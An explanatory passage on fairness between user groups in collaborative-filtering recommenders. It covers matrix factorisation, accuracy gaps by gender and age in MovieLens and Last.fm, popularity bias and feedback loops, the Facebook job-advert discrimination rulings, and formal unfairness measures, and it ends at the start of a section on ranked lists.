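# Fairness between user groups in collaborative filtering and recommender systems

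## How recommenders predict preferences, and what fairness between user groups means

A recommender system is software that picks films, songs, products, jobs, courses or other items that a particular person will probably want, out of a catalogue too large to browse. The usual technique is collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's preferences from the recorded ratings or behaviour of many users. If most people who liked *Alien* also liked *Blade Runner*, the system will probably suggest *Blade Runner* to someone who gives *Alien* five stars.

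The quality of these suggestions varies from person to person and sometimes by group. Ekstrand and Pera (2022) note in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys* that earlier research found recommender performance can differ between users of different genders and ages. User-group fairness, also called consumer fairness or user-side fairness, is fairness between such groups of people who receive recommendations. Whether a difference is unfair, and what would fix it, depends a good deal on how the system arrived at its predictions, so this section first explains how recommenders predict preferences.

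### The user-item matrix

A collaborative filter starts from a table called the user-item matrix, with one row per user and one column per item. Each cell holds what the system has recorded about that user and that item. Some systems record explicit feedback, which is opinions users give on purpose, such as star ratings or a thumbs-up. Others rely on implicit feedback, such as purchases, plays, clicks and browsing history.

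Implicit feedback requires no effort from the user, but it is harder to interpret. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, point out that it contains little evidence of dislike. Someone who never played a song may hate it or may never have heard of it. The meaning of a click also depends on the setting. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, observe that a click suggests usefulness in web search, whereas a news headline may satisfy a reader who never clicks on it. Researchers sometimes convert behaviour into something like a rating. Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, counted how often each user had played each artist in music-listening records and rescaled the logarithm of that count to run from 1 to 5.

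Most cells of a rating matrix are empty, a condition called sparsity. The test data that this field uses most is GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003), about one million film ratings from users of the MovieLens website, who also volunteered their gender, age and occupation. RecSysWiki's *MovieLens 1M Details* gives the exact counts: 1,000,209 ratings, 6,040 users and 3,706 films with at least one rating. The density, the share of cells with a rating in them, is therefore

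$$\frac{1{,}000{,}209}{6{,}040 \times 3{,}706} = \frac{1{,}000{,}209}{22{,}384{,}240} \approx 4.5\%.$$

More than 95% of the cells are blank, even though this dataset is fairly dense because it includes only people who rated at least 20 films. The data that Netflix released for its 2006 prediction contest had roughly 100 million ratings from 500,000 customers on 17,000 films, so only about 1.2% of the cells were filled.

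### Matrix factorisation

To fill in the blanks, many recommenders use matrix factorisation, a collaborative filtering method that gives each user and each item a short vector, or list of numbers, and predicts a rating from the inner product of the two. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, set out the standard version, which they used in leading entries to the Netflix contest. For user $u$ and item $i$ the predicted rating is

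$$\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + p_u \cdot q_i .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all ratings. The user bias $b_u$ measures how generous or harsh the user is overall, and the item bias $b_i$ measures how far the item sits above or below the average. ("Bias" here means an offset, not prejudice.) The vectors $p_u$ and $q_i$ account for the rest, which is how well the item's character matches the user's taste. In real systems, each vector has perhaps 20 to 100 numbers.

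Koren and colleagues work through the first three terms for a viewer named Joe and the film *Titanic*. The average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and Joe rates films 0.3 below average, so the estimate before accounting for taste is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. Suppose, for illustration, that Joe's vector is (1.0, −0.5) and the film's is (0.6, 0.4). Their inner product is 1.0 × 0.6 + (−0.5) × 0.4 = 0.4, so the full prediction is 3.9 + 0.4 = 4.3 stars.

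Nobody writes these vectors by hand. A computer starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them to minimise the regularised squared error over the set $K$ of known ratings:

$$\min \sum_{(u,i)\in K} \Big[ (r_{ui} - \hat r_{ui})^2 + \lambda\big(\lVert p_u\rVert^2 + \lVert q_i\rVert^2 + b_u^2 + b_i^2\big) \Big].$$

The squared term penalises wrong predictions, and the term with $\lambda$ (regularisation) penalises large numbers in the vectors and biases. Without regularisation, a model with so many adjustable numbers and so few ratings could reproduce the known ratings almost perfectly and still predict new ones badly.

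One common fitting procedure goes through the ratings one at a time. Say Joe in fact gave *Titanic* 5 stars, so the error $e$ is 0.7. The procedure moves each vector a small step in the direction that shrinks the error:

$$p_u \leftarrow p_u + \gamma(e\,q_i - \lambda p_u), \qquad q_i \leftarrow q_i + \gamma(e\,p_u - \lambda q_i).$$

With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.1 and the biases held fixed, Joe's vector becomes (1.032, −0.467), *Titanic*'s becomes (0.664, 0.361), and the prediction rises from 4.30 to 4.42. *Titanic*'s vector is also used to predict every other user's rating of the film, so Joe's rating changes those predictions too. This sharing makes the method collaborative, and it means that each user's predictions depend on who else is in the data.

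The objective sums errors over ratings rather than users, so a user with 500 ratings contributes 25 times as many terms as a user with 20. No term measures whether the errors fall mostly on one group. *Beyond Parity* (Yao and Huang, 2017), whose fairness methods build on this model, uses a close variant that averages the squared errors and applies the penalty once for each vector. Under that variant, a user with very few ratings has little data to pull their vector away from zero, so their predictions stay close to the two biases and mostly reflect what other users think of the film.

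### Predicting ratings and ranking items

Recommenders do two related jobs. One is rating prediction, which means predicting the ratings users will give as accurately as possible. The usual measure is root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, so a lower score is better. Netflix offered a million dollars to the first team to reduce its own system's RMSE, which was 0.9514 on the contest data, by 10%.

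Users mostly look at a short list of recommendations, though, and rarely at predicted ratings. Top-k recommendation means choosing and ordering the k items to show a user. *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Vassøy and Langseth, 2023) puts k typically between 5 and 20, because people's attention is limited. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Recommendation Utility Evaluation* (Amatriain, Castells and colleagues, 2012) described rating error as by far the dominant offline test, but also reported a general consensus that it was not enough.

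The standard score for a ranked list is NDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit to relevant items near the top. In its common form, a relevant item at position $j$ adds $1/\log_2(j+1)$ points, which is 1 for the first position, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third. NDCG is the list's total divided by the total for the best possible ordering.

Suppose a user's actual ratings for films A, B and C are 5, 2 and 4, and the system predicts 4.3, 3.9 and 3.6.

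| Film | Actual rating | Predicted rating | Place in list | Relevant (4 stars or more)? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.3 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3.9 | 2 | no | 0 |
| C | 4 | 3.6 | 3 | yes | 0.5 |

The list scores 1.5 points. The ideal order, with A and C on top, would score 1.63, so the NDCG is 1.5 / 1.63 = 0.92. The RMSE on the same predictions is 1.19.

Subtracting a full star from all three predictions worsens the RMSE to 1.37 but doesn't change the order of the films or the NDCG. A system could therefore underrate every item for women by the same amount and look clearly unfair on RMSE, yet still show them the same lists it would have shown otherwise. The user bias $b_u$ can never change a user's list, because it adds the same amount to every item. Conversely, errors too small to change the RMSE much can push the best items out of the top few places. A fairness result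 for predicted ratings therefore may not hold for ranked lists.

Researchers compute both scores on data they hold back from training. Boratto and colleagues, for instance, held back 20% of each user's interactions, choosing the most recent where dates were available. A film that a user would have loved but never rated normally counts as irrelevant in these tests, which is a problem when most of the matrix is blank.

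### Which groups, and fairness to whom

A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as gender, age or ethnicity, by which researchers group users to check fairness. These groups often simplify real differences between people. MovieLens 1M sorts users into seven age ranges, for example, and Boratto and colleagues merged these into two because many existing methods can handle only two groups. Ekstrand and colleagues accept such simplification as a starting point but warn against stopping there. By bias they mean a systematic deviation from some target, which is a fact about a system, while fairness concerns whether the treatment of people is acceptable by some moral, legal or ethical standard. A measured gap between groups is a bias in this sense, and showing that it is unfair takes a further argument.

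Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, distinguishes fairness to consumers, who receive recommendations, from fairness to providers, who supply the recommended items. A bank that recommends its own credit offers needs to consider only fairness to consumers. On the microlending site Kiva, lenders gain nothing directly from a recommendation, so the concern is fairness to providers, the borrowers seeking funding. A rental site must consider both, because minority applicants should see properties like those that white applicants see, and minority landlords should get good tenants at the same rate as white landlords.

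Providers compete for places on a recommendation list, but users mostly don't compete with each other. Ekstrand and Pera stress that in most domains, a good recommendation for one person takes nothing away from anyone else. They therefore treat a gap in recommendation quality between user groups as a sign that the system is failing to find good items for some users. Lowering quality for the better-served group would close the gap without helping anybody.

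Research on fairness between user groups has two main aims. Equity means that recommendations are equally accurate or useful for each group. Independence means that predictions or recommendations carry no information about the sensitive attribute.

A recommender can satisfy equity but fail independence. For example, one that predicts everyone's ratings without error satisfies equity, since no group gets worse predictions than another. But if men and women in the data differ in taste, its predictions differ in the same way, so it fails independence. Which aim makes sense depends on the concern. Someone concerned that older users get poor suggestions wants equity, while someone concerned that women see stereotyped job suggestions may want independence, even if the predictions become less accurate.

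### Why deleting the gender column settles nothing

Fairness through unawareness means withholding the sensitive attribute from the system. Vassøy and Langseth report that the field widely disregards this approach because other data can carry the same information. The approach is even weaker in collaborative filtering. The matrix factorisation model above uses only users, items and ratings, so any unfairness in its output arose without gender as an input.

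In Burke's example, a site recommends jobs, and men are more likely than women with similar qualifications to click optimistically on highly paid ones. The clicks enter the matrix, and fitting gives the users who made them vectors that match well with highly paid jobs. The site then shows more such jobs to people with similar click histories, who are mostly men, even though the system was never given users' gender.

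Film ratings show the same mechanism. Koren and colleagues factorised the Netflix matrix, which held ratings from anonymous customers, and looked at where well-known films fell along the most important dimension. Lowbrow comedies and horror films aimed at a male or adolescent audience were at one end, and serious dramas and comedies with strong female leads were at the other. The factorisation produced this dimension because it helped to predict ratings. Every user also has a position on it, and to the extent that men and women rate such films differently, that position helps to predict the user's gender. Koren and colleagues named the dimension by looking at the films and did not check it against customers' actual gender, so the example shows how gender information gets into the user vectors but not how much they contain. Later researchers measured the amount by training classifiers to predict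 gender from the vectors.

One reasonable objection is that if women and men do like different films, a model that learns this difference is working as intended. Burke agrees that personal preference is the essence of recommendation, and even with jobs, some people will happily take less pay for flexible hours or a shorter commute. But he argues that the operator has to decide which outcome matters, such as salary, and then control how the system distributes it between groups. Deleting the gender column from the data avoids that decision and makes the result harder to check, since nobody can compare outcomes for men and women without knowing which users are which.

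### Where the research came from

Work on this problem in recommenders goes back at least to *Enhancement of the Neutrality in Recommendation*, a 2012 paper by Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues at a workshop at RecSys, a conference on recommender systems. They later pursued independence by adding a term to the training objective that penalised differences between groups' average predicted ratings. In 2017, Burke presented a poster at a workshop on fairness in machine learning that introduced the division between consumers and providers that later surveys adopted. The same year, Yao and Huang argued against equal averages as a goal, because gender, age and race influence what people like and forcing the averages together could badly damage the recommendations. They proposed four measures that compare the groups' prediction errors instead. They used the example of a course recommender trained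 on data in which few women had taken computer science, so that the model might underestimate how much the next woman would enjoy it.

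## How unequal predictions arise

A recommender can serve one group worse than another even when every rating in its data is honest. Yao and Huang showed this with their simulated course recommender. Because they invented the students, they knew each student's true preferences and could introduce one flaw in the data at a time.

### Missing people and missing ratings

Two flaws in the data can lead to unequal predictions. Population imbalance means that different types of user appear in the data in different numbers. Observation bias means that certain types of user are more or less likely to rate certain types of item. Data on computer science courses could easily have both flaws, since women earned only 18% of bachelor's degrees in the subject in 2010. Most collaborative filtering methods assume that ratings are missing at random, which is false when there is observation bias.

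The simulation had 400 students and 300 courses. Yao and Huang grouped the students by gender and by whether they enjoy STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), and the courses into those that appeal to most women, STEM courses, and those that appeal to most men. Each student's rating was +1 for a course they liked and −1 for one they didn't. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the chance that a student in that group likes a course of that type. The second is the chance that the student's rating gets into the data when observations are biased.

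| Students | Courses appealing to most women | STEM courses | Courses appealing to most men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who don't enjoy STEM | 0.8 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.1 |
| Women who enjoy STEM | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
| Men who enjoy STEM | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.8 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.5 |
| Men who don't enjoy STEM | 0.2 / 0.05 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.35 |

In the unbiased version, every rating had a 0.4 chance of appearing in the data. The balanced population had 100 students of each type. In the imbalanced population, 40% of students were women who don't enjoy STEM, 40% were men who do, 10% were women who do, and 10% were men who don't.

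With balanced groups and unbiased observations, a single STEM course gets about 40 ratings from each of the four types of student, so women who enjoy STEM supply 40 of 160 ratings, or 25%. When the groups are unbalanced and the observations are biased, the expected numbers of ratings are 32, 16, 48 and 20, in the order of the table, and the share from women who enjoy STEM falls to 16 of 116, or 14%.

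Yao and Huang fitted ordinary matrix factorisation to all four combinations, five times each, and compared its predictions for the unrated courses with the true expected ratings. Overall prediction error and all four unfairness measures that compare the groups' errors were lowest with uniform data, higher with biased observations, higher still with biased populations, and highest with both biases. The exception was a measure that compares the groups' average predictions, which rose sharply with biased observations but hardly changed with biased populations.

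The preference table suggests why population imbalance did so much damage. Women who enjoy STEM have the same tastes in everything else as women who dislike it, so only their STEM ratings tell the two groups apart. In the imbalanced population, four in five women dislike STEM and four in five men like it. A model that learns only to separate typically female from typically male tastes will predict most students' STEM ratings quite well, but will be wrong about the women who enjoy STEM and the men who don't. In a balanced population, that distinction would not help predict STEM ratings, so the model would have to learn which students like STEM.

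With both flaws present, the gap between women and men in how far the model overestimated their ratings averaged 0.54, which is large for courses whose true expected ratings ran from −0.6 to 0.6. The gap in underestimation was only 0.11. Unequal overestimation was therefore the bigger problem in the simulation, although Yao and Huang motivated the work with talented women whose interest the system underestimates.

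The simulation shows that these flaws are enough to cause unfairness, but not how much of the unfairness in a real system they cause, because Yao and Huang chose the preferences and the gaps. It also leaves out the most obvious imbalance, unequal group sizes. Women made up half the students in every version, and only the mix of tastes within each gender changed. *The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation* (2019) counts 1,708 women and 4,330 men in MovieLens 1M.

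MovieLens shows signs of observation bias too. Yao and Huang compared how many films women and men had rated in each genre, and how highly they had rated them.

| Genre | Ratings per woman | Ratings per man | Women's average | Men's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 52.0 | 83.0 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| Science fiction | 31.2 | 50.5 | 3.42 | 3.44 |
| Crime | 17.5 | 23.9 | 3.65 | 3.68 |
| Romance | 54.8 | 37.0 | 3.64 | 3.55 |
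| Musical | 15.0 | 10.8 | 3.79 | 3.58 |

Women rated action films as highly as men did but rated far fewer of them. People mostly watch films they expect to enjoy, so women who would have hated an action film like *Die Hard* probably never rated it. The ratings therefore don't prove that women in general like action films as much as men do.

### Popularity and activity

Outnumbered users also have less influence over which items become popular. This matters because of popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to suggest popular items more often than users' tastes justify. Suppose that 72 of 100 users are men and 28 are women, roughly as in MovieLens. Half of the men and a fifth of the women like film A, while a fifth of the men and three-fifths of the women like film B. Film A then has about 42 fans and film B about 31. A system that relies on popularity ranks A above B for everyone,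 including the women, who are three times as likely to enjoy B.

How much a system relies on popularity depends partly on how much data it has about the user. Predictions for someone with few ratings rely more on other users' opinions, so light users tend to be recommended popular items.

Ekstrand and Pera (2017), in *The Demographics of Cool*, looked for the resulting gaps in MovieLens 1M and in the listening records of 359,347 users of the music site Last.fm. They tested several standard collaborative filtering methods and a baseline that recommends the most popular items. They measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score for each user that is 1 if the first relevant item is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. Several methods were moderately more accurate for the dominant demographic groups.

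Ekstrand and Pera then repeated the test with a procedure designed to cancel out the advantage that popular items have in evaluation. Several smaller groups, particularly age groups, now scored substantially higher than the larger ones, so the direction of a gap can depend on how researchers design the test. They left open which test better reflects users' real experience.

A year later, a larger follow-up, *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018), again found differences in accuracy between demographic groups in both film and music data. The differences sometimes corresponded to group size, but not always, so being in a minority is at most part of the explanation.

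Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2022), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, reproduced that study with a different model, matrix factorisation for implicit feedback. They used data from MovieLens 1M and from 358,868 Last.fm users, of whom 67% were male, 24% female and 9% of unstated gender. They hid a fifth of each test user's items, generated 1,000 recommendations per user and scored them with NDCG.

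Men got better recommendations than women on both the Last.fm and MovieLens datasets. This result is somewhat fragile, because the difference was not statistically significant under either of the two other ranking scores tested on Last.fm, or under one of the two on MovieLens. The pattern for age was more consistent. When Last.fm users were sorted into age groups of roughly equal size, recommendation quality declined gradually with age, a trend that was not visible in the original study's uneven age brackets. Users from countries with many Last.fm users also got better recommendations than those from countries with few, though quality did not rise with a country's wealth.

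The study charts these gaps and tests whether they could be due to chance, but gives no figures for their size. With this much data, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the study is much stronger evidence that the gaps exist than that they are large.

They then asked whether usage and popularity could explain the gaps. They measured usage by the number of plays on Last.fm or films rated on MovieLens, and popularity by a new score called the pop-index. A user has a pop-index of 8 if at least 8% of their items are each shared with at least 8% of other users. They then trained a second model to predict the quality of each user's recommendations from usage, pop-index, age, gender and, on Last.fm, country. As a check, they included the last digit of the user's ID, which should be unrelated to recommendation quality.

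In the full ranking, given in the study's preprint (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2021), usage was the best predictor on both datasets, followed by the pop-index and then age. On Last.fm, being male came 19th, only two places above the highest-ranked of the meaningless ID digits. Gender seems to have added very little there beyond the data on how much users listened and to what. On MovieLens, both genders ranked well above all the digits.

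Usage differed markedly between groups, as these shares of Last.fm users in the lowest and highest of seven usage bands show.

| Last.fm users | In the lowest usage band | In the highest usage band |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 13% | 16% |
| Women | 16% | 11% |
| Aged 18 or under | 11% | 17% |
| Aged 34 or over | 24% | 9% |

Popularity is a less convincing explanation for the gender gap in music. In the same study, about 62% of women and 54% of men had a pop-index of 8 or more, so women's listening was, if anything, more mainstream. Users with mainstream taste got better recommendations on MovieLens, but on Last.fm users with unusual tastes also got good ones, perhaps because a music recommendation can count as a hit even when the user already plays the artist.

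Neophytou and colleagues conclude that representation in the data may explain some of the demographic differences. They did not calculate how much of the age or gender gap would remain among equally active users, which would settle the question. They also argue that such an explanation would not make the system fair, because poor recommendations may be why some people use it less.

Popularity bias can also affect groups differently in ways that accuracy scores don't measure. *The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation* measured popularity lift, which is how much more popular a user's recommendations are than the items the user chose before. On MovieLens 1M, the lift was significantly higher for women than for men under every algorithm except SVD++, a variant of matrix factorisation. In music, *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (2021)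 found that most of the recommenders it tested intensified popularity bias for female users. The algorithms that amplified popularity less did not necessarily have lower ranking accuracy, as measured by NDCG.

These comparisons call for caution. In *Reproducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2024) re-examined three studies of whether popularity bias most affects people with niche tastes. The film and book studies had found that it does, while the music study had found no clear difference. Daniil and colleagues combined one study's data with another's procedures and traced much of the disagreement to the choice of evaluation strategy. The same algorithm, trained on the same data, could show popularity bias or not depending on how they tested it. They grouped users by taste rather than gender or age, but the gender findings are based on similar measurements.

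A pattern in one dataset may not hold for a group in general. Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains*, found that some differences between children's and other users' consumption reflect real differences between the age groups, while others appear only in particular datasets or domains.

### The feedback loop

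A recommender in use helps produce its own data. Yao and Huang point out that someone who never gets a recommendation for an item will probably never rate it, so the system gets no data on whether they would have liked it. Human advice has the same effect. If teachers rarely suggest STEM courses to women, a recommender trained on past enrolments starts with few ratings of STEM courses by women, and its own suggestions may then keep the number low.

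The feedback loop corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates. In a simplified example, women would rate a programming course 4.2 on average, but the first three women to take it give it an average of 3.4. A second course has a well-established average of 3.8 among women. A system that recommends the course with the higher average will recommend the second course to women. Few new women then take the programming course, so its estimate stays near 3.4.

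Suppose the first three women had instead averaged 4.8. The system would have recommended programming, more women would have taken it, and their ratings would have pulled the estimate down towards 4.2. Overestimates tend to be corrected in this way, while underestimates can last indefinitely. An average of three ratings is also much more likely to be far off than an average of 300, so the group with less data has more underestimates that can persist. Real systems are less rigid, and people also find courses in other ways, which weakens the loop but doesn't remove the asymmetry.

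Neophytou and colleagues describe a second loop that could turn a small gap between groups into a large one. If a group gets slightly worse recommendations, its members may use the service less or leave. They then contribute less data, and the system's recommendations for the group get worse again.

Their results are consistent with this account but don't prove it. A dataset collected once shows that light users get worse recommendations, but it can't show whether the light use or the worse recommendations came first. Neophytou and colleagues say researchers would need to follow users over time and change recommendations while people are using the service to separate cause from effect.

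Departures can make a failing system look good. Neophytou and colleagues cite earlier research which found that dissatisfied people may keep using a search engine only for easy queries. Those searches succeed, so measured quality is misleadingly high for the people the search engine serves worst. A similar effect may explain why the lightest Last.fm users got better recommendations than slightly heavier ones, possibly because they opened the site only to find something mainstream. Another possible explanation is that Last.fm asks new users to name a few favourite artists, which makes their early listening easy to predict.

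### Job adverts

Poor recommendations can do more harm with jobs than with films, because someone who never sees a job advert may miss the job. The best evidence of skewed delivery of job adverts comes from Facebook, where an advertiser chooses which users are eligible to see an advert and the platform decides which of them see it.

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali and colleagues audited how Facebook delivers adverts and found that delivery could be skewed along demographic lines even when advertisers set very inclusive targeting. The advertiser's budget and the advert's content each contributed significantly to the skew. The researchers attributed the skew partly to Facebook's predictions of how relevant an advert is to different groups of users, and partly to market and financial effects. For instance, if other advertisers were paying more to reach women, an advertiser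 with a small budget might reach mostly men without intending to.

The campaign group Global Witness later tested job adverts on Facebook in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. According to CNN, Facebook showed adverts for mechanics mostly to men and adverts for preschool teachers mostly to women. The tests led to four complaints by the Dutch group Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French group Fondation des Femmes.

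The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided the Dutch case on 18 February 2025. In Opinion 2025-17, it found that Meta Platforms Ireland, which runs Facebook's adverts in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender in displaying job adverts to Dutch users, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. Indirect discrimination means that a practice which looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage, so the finding did not require anyone at Meta to have intended to exclude women. The Institute relied on Dutch equal treatment legislation, which rests partly on European law, as the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira explains in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*.

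Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Institute objected that the algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women. The Institute thought Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm.

France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reportedly reached a similar conclusion later, in 2025. RAIBL's *French watchdog challenges meta's job ad algorithm*, an entry in an incident database, describes the same pattern, with some job ads going disproportionately to men and others to women. The entry is a brief secondary account and much weaker evidence than the reporting on the Dutch opinion.

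These cases show that a skew in what people see can amount to unlawful discrimination, but they are poor evidence about collaborative filtering for films. An advert's audience depends on its budget and on competing advertisers, whereas nobody bids to show a film to a MovieLens user. The budget also pays for a limited number of viewings, so showing the advert to more men can mean showing it to fewer women. Film suggestions have no such limit. A film lover can also search the catalogue for what the recommender left out, while a woman who never sees the mechanic's advert usually doesn't know it exists.

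The kind of unfairness also differs. In Yao and Huang's simulation, the system predicted people's preferences wrongly, and better data would have helped. Facebook's predictions, however, might be accurate. If women do click less often on adverts for mechanics, more data would only reinforce a click-maximising system's tendency to show those adverts mostly to men. Such a system could satisfy equity and still fail independence. The Dutch complaint was about who saw the adverts, regardless of how accurate the predictions were.

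## Measuring unfairness in predicted ratings and ranked lists

Researchers usually summarise unfairness between user groups in one number, but a recommender can look fair by one formula and unfair by another. Rampisela (2026) complains in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* that researchers propose and reuse many such measures without analysing them, so it is often unclear what kind of recommendations would get the best or worst score. For the measures that Yao and Huang introduced, some short algebra shows much of what leads to those scores.

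### Five measures for predicted ratings

Yao and Huang compare a disadvantaged group (here, women) with an advantaged one (here, men). Four of their five measures start from each group's average error on each item. Let $w_j$ be the average rating the system predicts for women on item $j$ minus the average rating women gave it, and let $m_j$ be the same for men. A negative error means the predictions for that group are too low on average. The averages include only people whose rating of the item is in the data.

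Value unfairness is the difference between the two errors, averaged over all $n$ items:

$$U_{\text{val}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |w_j - m_j| .$$

Value unfairness is high when the system overrates items for one group and underrates them for the other. For example, a course recommender might suggest STEM courses to men who aren't interested in them and fail to suggest them to women who are.

Absolute unfairness drops the direction of each group's error before comparing the two:

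$$U_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big|\,|w_j| - |m_j|\,\big| .$$

Underestimation unfairness compares only how far the system underrates items for each group, and overestimation unfairness compares only how far it overrates them:

$$U_{\text{under}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big|\max(0,-w_j) - \max(0,-m_j)\big|,$$

$$U_{\text{over}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big|\max(0,w_j) - \max(0,m_j)\big| .$$

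Yao and Huang suggest measuring underestimation when a missed recommendation does more harm than an unnecessary one, as when a top student never hears about a subject she would excel in. Measuring overestimation matters more when each suggestion takes a long time to evaluate, because the group with inflated predictions wastes more time.

Non-parity, which they adapted from Kamishima and colleagues' earlier work, ignores actual ratings altogether. It is the difference between the average of all predictions for women, $\bar y_W$, and the average of all predictions for men, $\bar y_M$:

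$$U_{\text{par}} = |\bar y_W - \bar y_M| .$$

If the system underrates a single course by 0.5 for women and overrates it by 0.5 for men, then $w = -0.5$ and $m = 0.5$. Value unfairness is |−0.5 − 0.5| = 1. Absolute unfairness is |0.5 − 0.5| = 0, because the errors are the same size. Underestimation is |0.5 − 0| = 0.5, and overestimation is |0 − 0.5| = 0.5. Non-parity depends on the predictions themselves, so the table below gives two sets of ratings that produce these errors.

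| | Same tastes | Different tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Women's average rating, actual / predicted | 4.0 / 3.5 | 4.5 / 4.0 |
| Men's average rating, actual / predicted | 4.0 / 4.5 | 3.5 / 4.0 |
| Value unfairness | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute unfairness | 0 | 0 |
| Underestimation unfairness | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Overestimation unfairness | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Non-parity | 1 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, the system predicts the same average rating for women and men, so non-parity is zero, even though women like the course a full point more than men do.

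All five formulas take an absolute value at the end, so none shows which group is worse off. If the system underrated the course for men and overrated it for women by the same amounts, the four error measures would be the same. The error measures also give every item equal weight, so a film with three ratings counts as much as one with 3,000. This makes the scores noisy on sparse data.

### How the measures are related

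On any one item, value unfairness equals underestimation unfairness plus overestimation unfairness. There are three cases to check.

- If the system overrates the item for both groups, underestimation is zero and overestimation is $|w_j - m_j|$, which is the value term.
- If it underrates the item for both groups, overestimation is zero and underestimation is $|w_j - m_j|$.
- If it underrates the item for one group and overrates it for the other, underestimation is the size of one error and overestimation is the size of the other. Since the errors have opposite signs, their sizes add up to $|w_j - m_j|$.

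The same is true after averaging over items, so

$$U_{\text{val}} = U_{\text{under}} + U_{\text{over}} .$$

Absolute unfairness cannot exceed value unfairness, because $\big||w_j| - |m_j|\big| \le |w_j - m_j|$ for any two numbers. The two are equal when both errors have the same sign, and absolute unfairness is smaller when the signs differ. Reporting all four error measures therefore gives less separate information than it seems to.

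This rules out an example in Yao and Huang's paper. Predictions for women are off by 2 points in either direction, predictions for men are within 1 point, and they describe absolute unfairness as high and value unfairness as possibly low. Under their formulas, if half of the women's predictions for a course are 2 points too high and half are 2 points too low, the women's average error is zero, and the two measures are equal and at most 1. If all the women's errors on a course are in the same direction, both measures are at least 1 for that course, even if that direction differs between courses.

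The example points to a real weakness, since errors can cancel within a group average. A system could be wrong by 2 points for every woman and exactly right for every man, yet score zero on all four error measures if the women's errors cancel. Comparing the two groups' RMSE would reveal the problem because squared errors can't cancel. This could easily matter in the course example, where a model might underrate STEM courses for women who enjoy them and overrate the same courses for women who don't.

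In Yao and Huang's published averages, underestimation and overestimation add up only roughly to value unfairness. For ordinary matrix factorisation on the simulated courses, underestimation of 0.107 and overestimation of 0.544 add up to 0.651, and the reported value unfairness is 0.649. On MovieLens, the corresponding figures of 0.107 and 0.153 add up to 0.260, but the reported value unfairness is 0.234.

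Rearranging the value formula gives it a simpler meaning. For each item,

$$|w_j - m_j| = \big|(\text{predicted gap between women and men}) - (\text{actual gap})\big| .$$

Value unfairness is therefore zero when the predicted difference between women's and men's ratings equals the actual difference, whereas non-parity is zero when the system predicts no overall difference. A high non-parity score may reflect a real difference in the ratings, as Yao and Huang point out about their simulation.

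### Comparing whole distributions

Predicted ratings can reveal a user's gender even when the averages for men and women are equal. Suppose that a system's predictions for men are all 3, while half of its predictions for women are 2 and half are 4. Both averages are 3, so non-parity is zero, but anyone with a prediction of 2 or 4 must be a woman. To address this problem, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2018) developed methods in *Recommendation Independence* that also reduce differences in variance, which their earlier approach had left in place.

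The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance compares all of the predictions for each group. Let $F_W(x)$ be the share of predictions for women that are $x$ or lower, and let $F_M(x)$ be the same share for men. The distance is the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \max_x |F_W(x) - F_M(x)| .$$

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when every prediction for one group is lower than every prediction for the other. In the example, half of the women's predictions and none of the men's are 2.5 or lower, so the distance is 0.5.

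Vassøy and Langseth define the measure this way, but *Fairness-Aware Recommendation of Information Curators* (2018) uses the area between the two cumulative curves, and the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) also describes the measure as an area. In the example, the area is 1, twice the largest gap. A reader can't compare Kolmogorov-Smirnov figures from different papers without checking which definition each one used.

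Under either definition, the distance pools predictions for all items, so opposite differences can cancel. Suppose a system covers equal numbers of romances and action films. If it predicts 4 for romances and 3 for action films for every woman, and the reverse for every man, the pooled distributions are identical and the distance is zero, even though a single prediction for a known film reveals the user's gender. Classifiers trained to predict gender from the user vectors can detect patterns like this.

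The distance also doesn't measure accuracy. A system that made random predictions, regardless of the user, would be useless to everyone but still have a distance close to zero.

### Measuring ranked lists

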